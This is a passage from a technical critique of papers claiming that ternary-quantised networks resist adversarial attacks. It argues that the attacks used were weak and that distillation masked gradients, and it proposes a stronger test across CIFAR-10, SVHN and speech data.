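The ternary network no longer had its 2023 lead over ResNetv1 on CIFAR-10, but it still beat DS-CNN on Speech Commands under most attacks. On SVHN, its undistilled version was ahead under FGSM, PGD and Square and behind under the other attacks.

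Several of the new attacks are still weak. Square uses random search, which is very unlikely to succeed in ten iterations. In the comparison with Quanos, PGD took seven steps of 2/255. Starting from the clean image, those steps can change a pixel by at most 14/255, so the attacks labelled 16/255 and 32/255 never used their full budgets.

The 2025 paper also adds defensive distillation, with the logits divided by 50 during training. This defence weakens gradient attacks by saturating the softmax, and Carlini and Wagner had already broken it. Saturation can also hinder Square, because the scores stay at exactly 1 and 0 after a small change to the input. The distilled network has a clean accuracy of 80.57% on CIFAR-10, the same as the 2023 ternary network, while the undistilled one has 75.58%. The 2023 results may therefore also come from a distilled network, although that paper never mentions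 distillation.

Quanos, the other published method used for comparison, sets each layer's bit-width by how sensitive that layer is to adversarial noise. Both papers show the ternary network well ahead of Quanos under FGSM and PGD. But Quanos used VGG-19, a different architecture, and in 2025 the group's own full-precision network also clearly beat it, so ternary weights can't be the reason for the lead.

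*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that a PreActResNet-18 adversarially trained on PGD examples keeps 46.95% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 and 11.48% at 32/255. If a network trained only on clean images appears to hold up well at 32/255 or beyond, a weak attack is a more likely explanation than real robustness.

### The test that would settle it

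The two papers do support the claim that a 410 KB ternary network can fit on a microcontroller and classify grey CIFAR-10 images with about 80% accuracy and SVHN digits with about 95%. The 2025 paper also applies the method to MobileNetV2, which shrinks from 8,796 KB to 102 KB and loses 3.4 points of clean accuracy. Nobody has published an attack on the smaller version.

The claim that ternary quantisation makes a network more accurate than its full-precision version looks wrong. In 2023 the full-precision version scored only 52.73% on clean CIFAR-10 images. In 2025, with a different optimiser, it scored 75.20%, almost the same as the undistilled ternary network. Poor training of the full-precision version probably explains most of the earlier gap.

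For robustness, the data show only that these particular attacks rarely fooled the ternary network. The 2025 code is public, so another group could find out more with one experiment:

1. Train the ternary network, its full-precision twin and a second twin with an explicit Jacobian penalty, using the same optimiser, the same grey images and several seeds. Leave out distillation. Train ResNetv1 on the same images.
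2. Attack all four at 2/255 and 8/255 on a scale from 0 to 1. Use Auto-PGD with the DLR loss and a straight-through estimator where needed, then Square with 10,000 queries, a label-only attack and examples transferred from the full-precision twin. Combine the results image by image.
3. Raise ε to 0.5 and confirm that accuracy falls to 10% or below.
4. Measure $\|J\|_F$ relative to the logit gap in each network.

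If the ternary network keeps clearly more accuracy than its plain twin, quantisation helps. If it also has the smaller relative Jacobian, and the penalised twin does equally well, Ayaz and colleagues are right about why, even though their proof fails. If all four networks drop to nearly zero at 8/255, the gains reported in 2023 came from the attacks used to measure them. For speech, the tester should first run unaltered recordings through the attack code to check that DS-CNN still scores 89%, then attack the waveforms of both networks at ε = 0.002.
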